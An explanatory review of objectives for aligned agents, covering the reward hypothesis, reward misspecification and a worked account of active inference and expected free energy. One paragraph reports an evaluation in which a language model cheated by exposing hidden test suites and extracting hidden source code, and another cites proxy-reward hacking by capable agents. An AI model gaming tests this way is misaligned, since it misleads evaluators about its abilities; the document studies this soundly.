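# Alternatives to reward maximisation as objectives for aligned agents

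## What is reward maximisation, and why would anyone replace it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent, a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them, learns from a numerical signal called the reward. The field's one standard of success is how well the agent maximises the reward it can expect to collect over time. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make such systems do what people want, have reasons to distrust that standard, and some have proposed others. One candidate is expected free energy, the score agents use to rank plans in active inference, an account of perception and action with roots in theoretical neuroscience. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (Millidge, 2021) extended active inference to deep neural networks. Other candidates use mutual information, a measure of how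 much one variable reveals about another. Some proposals keep an ordinary objective and limit how hard the agent pursues it.

### A robot, a dishwasher and a light

Suppose a household robot's job is to put away the dishes. The state is the whole situation at a given moment, including where the robot stands, what the cupboards hold, and whether the dishes in the closed dishwasher are clean. The robot's actions include looking at the dishwasher's indicator light, unloading the dishes into the cupboards, and leaving them where they are. An observation is whatever reaches its sensors, here "light on" or "light off". Because the robot cannot see inside the dishwasher, it has to infer whether the dishes are clean. This kind of problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An agent that sees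 the full state faces the simpler Markov decision process (MDP).

A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probability of each action, in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each step. For example, the designer might choose +10 for putting clean dishes away, −20 for putting dirty dishes in the cupboard, and 0 for leaving them. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ add up to r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂. The average of this sum over all possible futures is the policy's expected reward, also called expected return.

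If the dishes are equally likely to be clean or dirty, unloading at once has an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5, so the robot does better to leave them. Suppose the light is on 80% of the time when the dishes are clean and 20% of the time when they are dirty. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of the observation in that state, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the robot sees the light on, the probability that the dishes are clean becomes (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, and the expected reward of unloading is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. The light is on half the time, so with γ = 0.9 the policy "look, then unload only if the light is on" has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.8. This is better than unloading blindly or doing nothing, so the reward-maximising robot looks first, even though the designer put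 no value on information.

Three further quantities measure what the look achieved. Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a distribution, −Σ p log₂ p. For the even odds it is −(0.5 log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit, and for odds of 0.8 to 0.2 it is about 0.72 bits. KL divergence measures how far one distribution p lies from another, q, as Σ p log₂(p/q). From the new belief to the old one it is 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28 bits. It is never negative, it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it is not symmetric: swapping p and q here gives about 0.32. Mutual information is the average fall in entropy that one variable brings about in another, so between the light and the dishes it is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. The match with the KL divergence is no accident. Mutual information equals the average KL divergence from the updated belief to the prior one, and in this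 example both readings of the light move the belief equally far. (Natural logarithms give the same quantities in nats.)

### Can a reward express every goal?

The case for reward maximisation as a universal standard rests on the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal received over time. As stated, this is too vague to prove or refute. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) suggest treating reward as a notation. A reward of 7 or a sequence like 2, −1, 0, 4 means nothing by itself; a reward function gets its meaning from the preferences it represents. One can then ask which preferences reward functions can express.

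Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the most complete answer. They take a goal to be a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a record of observations and actions. Given some assumptions about how preferences over histories carry over to policies, they prove that a Markov reward, one that depends only on the latest step, can represent the goal if and only if the preference obeys five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

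- Completeness: any two prospects are comparable, if only as equally good.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, does not reverse the preference between them.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four axioms already guarantee a utility for whole histories, and one could define the reward at each step as the change in that utility. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence by requiring that adding the same step before two possible futures multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, the discount for that step.

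The dispute is therefore about the axioms, which some ordinary goals violate. A person who cannot compare tidiness with privacy violates completeness. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a constraint, such as tidying as much as possible while keeping average noise under a limit, can violate both independence and continuity.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found tasks that no Markov reward captures. In one such task, a robot passes through the hall and then the bedroom each evening, and should leave a lamp on in exactly one of them. The state records only which room the robot is in. Two policies are acceptable: on then off, and off then on. Any reward that makes both optimal must make "on" and "off" equally good in the hall, and equally good in the bedroom, so leaving both lamps on, or both off, is also optimal. A reward does work if the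 state also records what the robot did in the hall. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, no Markov reward could express some of the sets. They give an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

More memory does not help with every task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state". This instruction concerns what the robot could do, while a reward scores what it does. In one known flat, the designer could penalise every spot from which the robot cannot get back to the charger. But those spots change with the floor plan, so no single reward works in all flats. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. They prove similar limits for the standard forms of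 risk aversion and for combining several objectives by anything other than a weighted sum. Modal tasks matter most for what follows, because objectives that protect someone's options are modal.

How much should these results count against reward? Less than their titles suggest.

Skalse and Abate note that any single policy that is deterministic and does not change over time is optimal under some reward. A designer who is content with one of the two lamp routines, say on then off, can therefore reward that one. The difficulty arises when a reward must make both routines optimal and no others. Skalse and Abate mostly use a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies correctly, including the poor ones. Training in a complex environment rarely reaches the optimum, so it matters how the reward ranks the policies that fall short. There is also no obvious better notation. *On The Expressivity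 of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and found none that is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise. The stronger case against reward is about the rewards people actually write.

### What goes wrong with the rewards people write

The dish robot's reward consists of three numbers, none of which accounts for noise, chipped glasses or the cat asleep in front of the dishwasher. A designer could add terms for these, but Abel and colleagues quote Michael Littman's remark that it is hard to put a dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a dropped fork.

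*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. If the robot's optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the robot could use anything left of it to increase an included one. Under a further condition on preferences and resources, the person's utility falls below any given level, provided the omitted attributes can fall far enough. The paper gives the example of a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two the designer includes, overall utility eventually falls, though with revenue and engagement it rises at first. The proof depends on attributes competing for resources, so if the robot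 can preserve an omitted attribute without getting less of the included ones, the theorem gives no reason to expect it to sacrifice that attribute.

An incomplete reward may do little harm while the agent is weak. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines *reward misspecification* as the failure of a written reward, or proxy, to preserve the preference order of the true objective. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation raises the proxy at the true objective's expense. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents obtained more proxy reward and less true reward, with true reward dropping sharply past a certain level of capability.

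In June 2026, the research nonprofit METR evaluated OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated on some tasks (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. The model once packed exploits into intermediate submissions to expose a hidden test suite, and another time it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The evaluation was meant to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a person needs for the task. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, 71 hours when it discarded those runs, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement, and the 95% interval around the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 to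 11,400 hours.

The episode shows how far a score can diverge from the ability it is supposed to measure when a capable system exploits flaws in the scoring. It is weaker evidence about training, since METR tested a finished model and did not trace the cheating to any particular reward. METR also thinks the prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective defined on outcomes produces catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people value. The danger comes from the agent's capability. A robot running on an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward rearranges the world to suit that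 reward. The result assumes an agent that already knows how its environment works, so it gives no date or capability level at which the danger begins.

People also change their minds. The dish robot's owner may want the glasses in the cupboard on Monday but on the table on Tuesday, when she has guests. A reward written on Monday doesn't account for this change. Abel and Ho observe that researchers typically take goals as fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who revises the proxy at regular intervals can gain from the robot even under adversarial assumptions. But the true preferences in their model never change, so this helps with preferences the proxy omitted more than with preferences that change. Another option, used in assistance games, is to keep reward but treat it as something only the person knows.

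### Four questions for any objective

A replacement for reward has to do better on at least some of these points, and we can check whether it does by asking four questions.

Marklund and colleagues measure, in bits, how much information a designer must supply. The mutual information between the true reward and the proxy is a lower bound on this amount. An objective that needs no reward may still need a lot of information in another form, such as a probability distribution over preferred outcomes.

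An objective that is sound in theory may require so much computation that an agent can only use approximations that behave differently. The dish robot took one look and had two cases to consider. Ten looks would produce 1,024 possible sequences of readings, and a realistic home has far more than one hidden fact.

Objectives for agents differ in how they represent the human's goal. A designer can encode the goal beforehand in fixed numbers, or the agent can hold a belief about the goal and revise it while watching the person. An agent that merely keeps the person's options open doesn't need to represent the goal.

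A robot that stands idle because its objective gives it too little reason to act is a nuisance, but Marklund and colleagues worry about one that competently pursues the wrong goal. Removing the word "reward" from the objective does not by itself prevent this failure.

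## How does an agent choose actions by expected free energy?

The designer of an active inference agent gives it a probabilistic model of its surroundings and, instead of a reward function, a probability distribution over outcomes that serves as its goal. The framework grew out of the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and it treats action as another way of making a prediction come true. Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, gave the example of a cup of tea in his interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. A person who predicts that they will be holding the cup, but whose hand is empty, can remove the error by dropping the prediction or by picking up the cup.

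After each observation, the agent updates its beliefs, predicts what each plan would lead to, scores the plans, and acts. It updates its beliefs by minimising *variational free energy*, which measures how badly they account for the observations it already has. It scores plans by *expected free energy*, written G, where lower is better. *Unveiling the Aha! moment* points out that G is "expected" because a plan's observations lie in the future, so the agent has to average over them.

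### Two doors and a cue

A prize is behind one of two doors and an electric shock is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, read a cue that points to the prize 90% of the time, or wait. It has five possible observations: the prize, the shock, a cue pointing left, a cue pointing right, and a blank if it waits.

The agent's generative model is its account of how hidden states and actions produce these observations. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) builds it from tables of probabilities. Table A holds the probability of each observation in each hidden state, such as 0.9 for a cue pointing left when the prize is on the left. Table B holds the probability of each next state after each action. In this example, the agent goes where it chooses and the prize doesn't move. Table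 D holds the starting beliefs, 0.5 for each door.

Active inference papers usually use "policy" to mean a fixed sequence of actions, which is narrower than a rule for acting in every situation. "Plan" is a less confusing word for this.

### Forming a belief

Suppose the agent reads the cue and it points left. Write p(s) for the agent's earlier belief about the hidden state s, p(o|s) for the probability of the observation o in that state, and q(s) for a candidate new belief. The variational free energy of the candidate is

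F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E[ln p(o|s)],

where E is an average under q. The KL divergence is the candidate's *complexity*, the distance it has moved from the earlier belief. The average log probability is its *accuracy*, which is high if the belief makes the observation likely. An agent that ignores the cue and stays at 0.5 for the left door pays nothing for complexity but has poor accuracy, and F is 1.204 nats. An agent that jumps to certainty gains accuracy and pays heavily for complexity, and F is 0.799. The minimum, 0.693, lies at 0.9, which is the answer Bayes' rule gives.

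A second way of writing F explains why:

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o).

Here p(s|o) is the exact Bayesian belief, and −ln p(o) is the *surprise* of the observation, which measures how improbable the observation is and doesn't imply that the agent feels anything. A KL divergence is never negative, so F cannot be less than the surprise, and the two are equal only when the agent's belief matches p(s|o) exactly. The cue was equally likely to point either way, so its surprise is −ln 0.5 = 0.693.

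With two doors, Bayes' rule is easy to apply exactly. But the exact calculation requires p(o), a sum over every combination of hidden states that could have produced the observation, which is infeasible to compute in a complex model. Minimising F avoids this sum. The agent searches within a manageable family of beliefs, such as those that give each time step its own separate distribution, and picks the one with the lowest F. Da Costa and colleagues note that the choice of family involves a trade-off between the quality of the beliefs and the computation they require.

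### Preferences as probabilities

The goal of the two-door agent is a list of probabilities: 0.60 for the prize, 0.01 for the shock, and 0.13 for each of the two cue readings and the blank. These *prior preferences* are not forecasts, so the agent does not lower the 0.60 after a run of shocks. Kulveit calls the usual device a "fixed prior", though he dislikes the term. His example is body temperature. A person who gets cold cannot become content by expecting a lower temperature, so they have to warm up. He says that without something fixed in this way, the agent would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable.

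*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) defines the cost of an outcome as minus the logarithm of its preferred probability. The prize therefore has a cost of 0.511 nats, a neutral observation 2.040, and the shock 4.605. The prize is 60 times as probable as the shock in the preference distribution, so their costs differ by the logarithm of 60, about 4.1 nats. A designer who already has rewards can convert them by making each outcome's preferred probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, as in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026). This conversion does not settle whether an agent with such preferences does anything that a reward maximiser would not.

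Because the probabilities sum to one, the designer can make the prize more probable only by making something else less probable, and must also give a probability to dull outcomes such as a blank. Giving the shock a probability of zero is dangerous because its penalty would be infinite, and every plan with any chance of a shock, however small, would score equally badly.

Preferences must also stay out of perception, or the agent would tend to believe whatever it preferred. Parr and Friston (2019) note in *Generalised free energy and active inference* that under expected free energy, preferences over outcomes are not part of the generative model. The two-door agent works out where the prize is from tables A, B and D, and uses its preferences only to score plans.

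### Two ways to write the score

*Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) describes G as the surprise an agent expects from its future observations under its preferences. For a plan π, let q(s|π) and q(o|π) be the probabilities the agent predicts for hidden states and observations, and let C(o) be the preference distribution. One standard form is

G(π) = KL[q(o|π) ‖ C(o)] + E[H(o|s)].

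The KL divergence is the *risk*, the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. The remaining term is the *ambiguity*, the entropy H the observation would still have if the agent knew the hidden state. Opening a door has no ambiguity, since the prize's location determines what the agent will find. The cue is wrong 10% of the time, so its ambiguity is 0.325 nats. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows that only risk remains when the agent sees the full state.

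The other standard form follows in two steps. By definition, the risk equals −H[q(o|π)] − E[ln C(o)], minus the entropy of the predicted observations and minus their expected log preference. Substituting this and grouping the entropies gives

G(π) = −E[ln C(o)] − (H[q(o|π)] − E[H(o|s)]).

The bracket is the mutual information between state and observation, which active inference papers call the expected *information gain*. So G is minus expected log preference minus information gain. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) notes that risk and ambiguity each contain one of the two terms in the information gain, so neither looks like curiosity on its own.

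Both forms give the same scores for the two doors, in nats:

| Action | Expected cost, −E[ln C(o)] | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door blind | 2.558 | 0.693 | 1.865 | 0 | 1.865 |
| Read the cue | 2.040 | 0.368 | 1.347 | 0.325 | 1.672 |
| Wait | 2.040 | 0 | 2.040 | 0 | 2.040 |
| After reading, open the indicated door | 0.920 | 0.325 | 0.595 | 0 | 0.595 |

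Opening a door without reading the cue brings the prize or the shock with equal probability, so its expected cost is the average of 0.511 and 4.605. It also reveals where the prize is, which lowers G by ln 2 = 0.693. Reading the cue has the same expected cost as waiting but reduces the agent's uncertainty from 0.693 to 0.325, so it has the lowest G. After the cue points to a door, the agent expects the prize there with probability 0.9. Opening that door then has a G of 0.595, far lower than waiting or reading the cue again.

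More troublingly, the agent prefers a blind opening to waiting. Waiting ranks ahead on expected log preference alone (2.040 against 2.558, where lower is better), but information gain reverses the order. The agent accepts an even chance of a shock because either result reveals where the prize was, and G includes that information in full even if the game ends there and the agent can never use it. The dish robot described earlier, by contrast, looked at the indicator light only because looking improved its later decision about unloading. A small change to the preferences can also reverse the ranking. Waiting moves back ahead if the designer cuts the shock's share from 0.01 to below about 0.007, and few designers could justify their choice of this number to three decimal places.

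### When the preferences are about states

Designers can also state preferences over hidden states, C(s). The risk then becomes KL[q(s|π) ‖ C(s)], and the two forms can come apart. Written out, the score is the average of

ln q(s|π) − ln C(s) − ln p(o|s).

The product C(s)p(o|s) is a joint distribution over states and observations, which one can call the preference model. It also factors as C(o)C(s|o), where C(s|o) is what someone who started from the preference model would believe after seeing o. Replacing one product with the other, then adding and subtracting the log of the agent's own updated belief q(s|o,π), gives

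G(π) = −E[ln C(o)] − information gain + E[KL[q(s|o,π) ‖ C(s|o)]].

The additional KL term is zero only if the agent's posterior matches the preference model's for every observation the agent might make. Otherwise it raises the score.

Suppose a designer's preferences over states give probability 0.8 to the prize being behind the left door, while keeping 0.13 for waiting. An agent that waits sees a blank, which reveals nothing, so it still assigns 0.5 to each door. The KL divergence between that belief and the preferred 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.223, which raises the score for waiting to 2.263. The penalty comes from a fact about the world that waiting cannot change. This term can change which plan the agent chooses only if it differs between plans.

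Da Costa and colleagues assume that this term is small when they replace risk over states with risk over outcomes. That may be reasonable when the preference model differs from the agent's model only in how desirable the outcomes are, but it depends on the problem. Papers that use the same name for G may also compute different quantities. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) distinguishes four formulations and treats unifying them as a problem to solve. Researchers also dispute how the formula follows from the theory's first principles.

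### Curiosity about the model itself

The two-door agent knows that the cue is 90% accurate. If it didn't, it could also learn the cue's accuracy, and many versions of G add a reward for such learning. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) subtracts a *novelty* term from risk and ambiguity. Novelty is the expected information gain about the model's parameters, such as the entries of table A. Ambiguity and novelty both concern uncertain observations, but Nuijten and colleagues explain that ambiguity depends only on how noisy the observations are in a given state, while novelty depends on how much the agent has left to learn. A coin that the agent knows to be fair is ambiguous but offers no novelty, whereas a coin of unknown bias offers both.

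Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, tested the effect of novelty on a simulated rat in a maze of 64 squares, some of which gave a mild shock. The rat did not know which squares gave shocks, and had no preference for any location. Over 64 moves it visited nearly every square and learned the layout of the maze, but it walked over the shocks to do so. When the researchers removed the information terms and left only the expected cost, the rat made one move, went back to its starting square and stayed there.

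### From scores to an action

The agent turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each plan's probability proportional to exp(−G). Among the four opening moves, this gives 0.30 for reading the cue, 0.25 for each door and 0.21 for waiting. For plans already under way, the agent can also subtract each plan's variational free energy from −G, which lowers the probability of plans that predicted recent observations badly.

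These odds are close together, so the agent's behaviour depends on how it uses them to select an action. Da Costa and colleagues add up the probabilities of all plans that share the same next action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total, which here is reading the cue. An agent that drew its action at random from the same probabilities would open a door without reading the cue about half the time. A *precision* parameter γ can sharpen the odds by replacing exp(−G) with exp(−γG). At γ = 16, the probability of reading the cue rises to 0.91. Because G alone does not determine behaviour, a safety argument about an active inference agent also has to specify the precision and the selection rule.

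### Planning for what the agent will know

So far, the agent has scored one move at a time. Reading the cue scored slightly better, at 1.672 against 1.865, but its score left out how the reading would help the agent with later moves. *Sophisticated inference*, named after the economics term for having beliefs about beliefs, includes this benefit. For each possible move, the agent imagines each observation that might follow, works out what it would then believe, and scores its next move from that imagined belief. The value of the first move is its own G plus the average G of what comes after.

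Now suppose the two-door agent has two moves and must stay at any door it opens. If it reads the cue and then opens the indicated door, its total expected free energy is 1.672 + 0.595 = 2.267. If it opens a door blind, the second move is the same even gamble with nothing left to learn, and the total is 1.865 + 2.558 = 4.423. Waiting and then reading the cue totals 3.712. (For simplicity, these totals assume that the agent takes the best second move, whereas *Sophisticated Inference* weights the possible second moves by their probabilities.) At a precision of 1, the probability of reading the cue first rises from 0.30 with one move to 0.68 with two. Opening a door blind also becomes less likely than waiting, because the agent now takes into account that it would have to stay there.

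Friston and colleagues ran a similar test with simulated rats in a T-shaped maze. One upper arm held a reward and the other a shock, and a cue in the lower arm indicated which was which with 95% accuracy. At first, a rat that planned two moves ahead and a rat that planned only one both went to the cue, although the second was less sure of its choice. When the researchers made the cue slightly unpleasant, the two-move planner still went to it and then to the reward, while the one-move planner stayed at the starting point, avoiding every shock but never finding the reward. Because the simulations are deterministic and the maze is tiny, they illustrate the mechanism but provide little evidence of how common such failures are.

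An agent that looks further ahead also needs to consider plans whose later actions depend on what it observes. In the fixed sequence "read the cue, then open the left door", opening the door is still an even gamble because the cue is as likely to point right as left, and the two steps add up to 1.672 + 1.865 = 3.537. The plan "read the cue, then open whichever door it indicates" scores 2.267, but a planner limited to fixed sequences never considers it. Replanning after each observation does not fully solve the problem, since the agent has to choose its first move before the observation arrives.

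Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, built a small environment, the Reactivity Maze, to compare sophisticated inference with standard expected free energy planning over fixed action sequences. A cue reveals which of two locations is the goal and then moves the agent to a random spot, so the right next move depends on both the goal and where the agent lands. The correct goal scores 1, the wrong one scores −1, and a safe fallback that requires no information scores 0.33. Over 100 episodes, sophisticated inference reached the correct goal 95% of the time, compared with 12% for standard planning.

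The other agents in the comparison help explain the gap. One could make its later actions depend on what it found, but its objective gave no credit for gaining information. It never visited the cue and reached the correct goal 44% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Another had the full active inference objective, but Nuijten and de Vries prevented its planned actions from depending on future states. It visited the cue in every episode but reached the correct goal in only 1% of them. When they removed that restriction, an agent with the same objective succeeded 98% of the time without any tree search. So an agent needs both a reason to seek information and a way to plan for using it, and G supplies only the reason. Nuijten and de Vries designed the maze to separate these two ingredients, so the percentages are not estimates of performance elsewhere.

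Sophistication requires a lot of computation. With four actions and two possible observations after each, looking ten moves ahead produces about a billion branches. Friston and colleagues therefore stop following a branch once the probability of an action or outcome along it drops below 1/16. An unlikely outcome still counts towards the score of the move that produces it, but the agent doesn't plan beyond it. If a move has a 5% chance of leading to a harmless outcome that is followed by disaster one step later, the move's score doesn't include the disaster.

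## Does expected free energy ask for anything that a reward could not?

A designer can convert a reward into prior preferences, and convert preferences back into a reward by taking logarithms. Expected free energy contains the expected log preference and a second term, which is an entropy or an information gain depending on how one writes expected free energy. Without the second term, an active inference agent would be a reward maximiser in different notation. The second term makes the objective different only if it changes the agent's behaviour in a way that no choice of reward could.

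### Where the two objectives agree

*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* gives conditions under which the extra term does not change the reward an agent can expect. It assumes finitely many states, actions and time steps, and an agent that already knows the reward and how each action changes the state. If some of the state is hidden, the agent must also infer it exactly. Preferences take the form C(s) ∝ exp(βR(s)), where R is the reward and β, the inverse temperature, sets how sharply the preferences favour better states. One more unit of reward makes a state about 2.7 times as probable under the preferences when β = 1, and about 148 times as probable when β = 5.

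When the agent sees the full state, a plan's expected free energy is, up to a constant, minus β times its expected reward, minus the entropy of the states it leads to. As β grows, the reward term increasingly outweighs the entropy term. In the limit of infinite β (the zero-temperature limit), every plan that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. For any two plans with different expected rewards, a large enough finite β makes the agent prefer the one with more reward. If one plan has 0.1 more expected reward and the other has 0.5 nats more entropy, the agent prefers the first once β exceeds 5.

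The limit applies to the agent's choices, not to the preferences themselves. A designer who wrote down the limiting preferences would assign zero probability to every state worse than the best, which would make the penalties for those states infinite.

When plans have equal expected reward, the agent still prefers the one with the highest entropy over future states. The paper describes this as keeping options open, which overstates it, because a plan that sends the agent to one of ten rooms at random has high entropy even if it can't leave whichever room it enters. If states are hidden, the tie-breaker also subtracts the expected entropy of observations given the states, so the agent favours states that it will be able to recognise.

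Choosing the best plan from a list also doesn't guarantee acting optimally. A policy is *Bellman optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected future reward from any state at any time. Backward induction finds such a policy by working out the best last action in every state, then the best second-to-last action, and so on back to the present. The standard active inference scheme, which scores fixed sequences of actions, is guaranteed to be Bellman optimal only when it plans a single move.

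Suppose a robot can take a guaranteed reward of 0.7 or enter a lift that stops at one of two floors at random. On one floor the left door leads to a reward of 1, and on the other the right door does. The other doors lead to nothing. A robot that looks at the floor number before choosing a door always gets 1. But the standard agent compares only fixed sequences of actions, and "lift, then left door" has an expected reward of only 0.5, so it takes the 0.7, however sharp its preferences are. Sophisticated inference lets later actions depend on what the agent observes. In the zero-temperature limit it coincides with backward induction, and is therefore Bellman optimal over any finite horizon. The published algorithm does not generally infer hidden states exactly, so in practice its reward depends on how good its approximations are.

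### A goal that includes failures

Away from the zero-temperature limit, a designer who sets a preference of 0.8 for an outcome might unexpectedly get an agent that brings it about only 80% of the time, even when it could do so every time. Suppose a robot carries trays of glasses, and its designer gives a probability of 0.8 to an intact tray and 0.2 to a dropped one. The robot sees everything relevant, so the score it minimises is the KL divergence between the outcomes it predicts and the outcomes it prefers. If it walks slowly, it never drops a tray and scores ln(1/0.8) = 0.223 nats. It hurries instead, because it then drops one tray in five, which matches the preferences exactly and scores 0.

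A reward maximiser with the log preferences as its reward would walk slowly, because walking slowly has an expected reward of −0.223 and hurrying has one of −0.500. Expected free energy subtracts the hurried plan's entropy of 0.500 nats, which cancels the whole penalty for the broken glasses. In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, Wei (2024) calls this perspective distribution matching, as opposed to reward maximisation.

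Sharper preferences reduce the effect. If the designer raises the odds from 4:1 to 16:1, walking slowly scores 0.061 and hurrying scores 0.115, so the robot slows down. But a pace at which it dropped one tray in 17 would score 0 and beat both. The ideal plan includes some failures unless the preferences are infinitely sharp.

No fixed reward for dropping or not dropping a tray can make one drop in five the unique best result. Expected reward changes linearly with the drop rate, so the best rate is either 0% or 100%, unless both outcomes have the same reward and every rate is equally good. The designer could reward hurrying directly, but would have to know in advance how many trays a hurrying robot drops.

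In *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026) study an agent whose model of the world stays fixed while it plans, and whose policy can respond to the state it reaches. They prove that minimising expected free energy is then a *convex MDP*, a generalisation of reinforcement learning in which the agent minimises a convex function of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Every term except the entropy of the states is linear in those frequencies, as an ordinary reward would be. The entropy adds −ln q(s) − 1 to the reward for arriving in state s, where q(s) is the probability that the current policy leads there at that time. The reward therefore changes with the policy, falling as the agent visits the state more often.

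For a robot that currently drops 10% of its trays, an intact tray is worth ln(0.8/0.9) − 1 = −1.12 and a dropped one is worth ln(0.2/0.1) − 1 = −0.31. The next policy update therefore makes drops more likely. When it drops 20%, both outcomes are worth −1 and the policy stops changing.

This also means that the robot might break glasses on purpose. Suppose it can only carry the tray safely or throw it on the floor. An agent that scores the two plans separately gives carrying 0.223 and throwing 1.609, so it always carries the tray. An agent that optimises a whole policy can do better by choosing at random, throwing one tray in five. In a test on a 5 × 5 grid, where preferences depended on the distance to a goal, Milosevic and colleagues found that their agent's planned visits stayed spread across the grid, while a reinforcement learning agent went directly to the goal.

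### What information is worth to a reward maximiser

Active inference treats information gain as an objective in its own right, as *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) explains. But a reward maximiser can seek information too, as the dish robot did when it checked the light. To compare the two objectives on one problem, we can take the agent with two doors and a cue, remove information gain from its objective, and use its log preferences as a reward. The agent plans two moves, and this time it can change doors after the first.

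If the reward maximiser reads the cue and then opens the indicated door, its expected reward is −2.040 − 0.920 = −2.960. If it opens a door immediately, the expected reward for that move is −2.558. That move reveals where the prize is, and taking the prize on the next move adds −0.511, for a total of −3.069. The reward maximiser therefore reads the cue first.

With the information gain restored, the two plans have expected free energies of 2.267 and 2.376, which still differ by 0.109. Both plans end with the agent knowing where the prize is, so both include the same 0.693 nats of information gain, and this bonus cancels. The bonus can change a decision only when one plan reveals more than another, or when the agent doesn't look far enough ahead to see how the information will help. For example, a reward maximiser that planned a single move would be indifferent between reading the cue and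 waiting.

Wei gives a general account of this. A Bayes-optimal reinforcement learning agent plans for how each future observation would change its beliefs and later choices. The standard active inference agent plans as if no further observations will arrive, so its plans leave out the benefit of acting on them. The information gain bonus makes up for part of this loss. Wei proves an upper bound on how much less reward such an agent gets than the Bayes-optimal one, and the bound is lower than for an agent that plans the same way without the bonus.

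The result is limited because, with a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards no larger than 1, the bonus removes only about 1% of the part of the bound that comes from missing information. A lower upper bound also doesn't guarantee that the agent collects more reward. Wei assumes that every action the agents take brings at least 2 nats of expected information gain, which he acknowledges is conservative, but the two-door problem contains only 0.693 nats in total.

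Under sophisticated inference, the expected log preference already includes how useful information is to the agent, and the score adds the information gain to that. Wei warns that such an agent may gather more information than its task warrants. The two-door agent did this when, with one move left, it preferred opening a door blind to waiting. Sharpening the preferences helps here too, because multiplying every log preference by λ divides the relative weight of information by λ. The agent waits once λ exceeds 1.34.

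### Rewards on beliefs

A reward that depends only on the environment's state gives an agent no credit for learning something it will never use. But one can recast a POMDP as a *belief MDP*, in which the state is the agent's belief and each observation moves the agent from one belief to another. Wei writes expected free energy as an ordinary sum of rewards for this MDP. The reward at each step is the expected log preference plus the expected information gain, both calculated from the current belief and action.

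Reinforcement learning already had rewards that depend on the agent's belief. Wei points to the ρ-POMDPs that Araya and colleagues introduced in 2010, five years before the earliest paper on expected free energy that he cites. They suit tasks whose purpose is to gather information, such as exploring an area. A typical reward is the negative of the expected entropy of the agent's belief after the next observation.

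Negative entropy is close to information gain, and the two rank the moves in the two-door problem identically. They differ if the agent knows where the prize is and can press a button that moves it at random. Negative entropy is highest if the agent leaves the button alone and stays certain. Information gain is zero while the agent stays certain but positive each time it presses the button and then reads the cue, so an agent with only the information-gain term would create uncertainty in order to resolve it.

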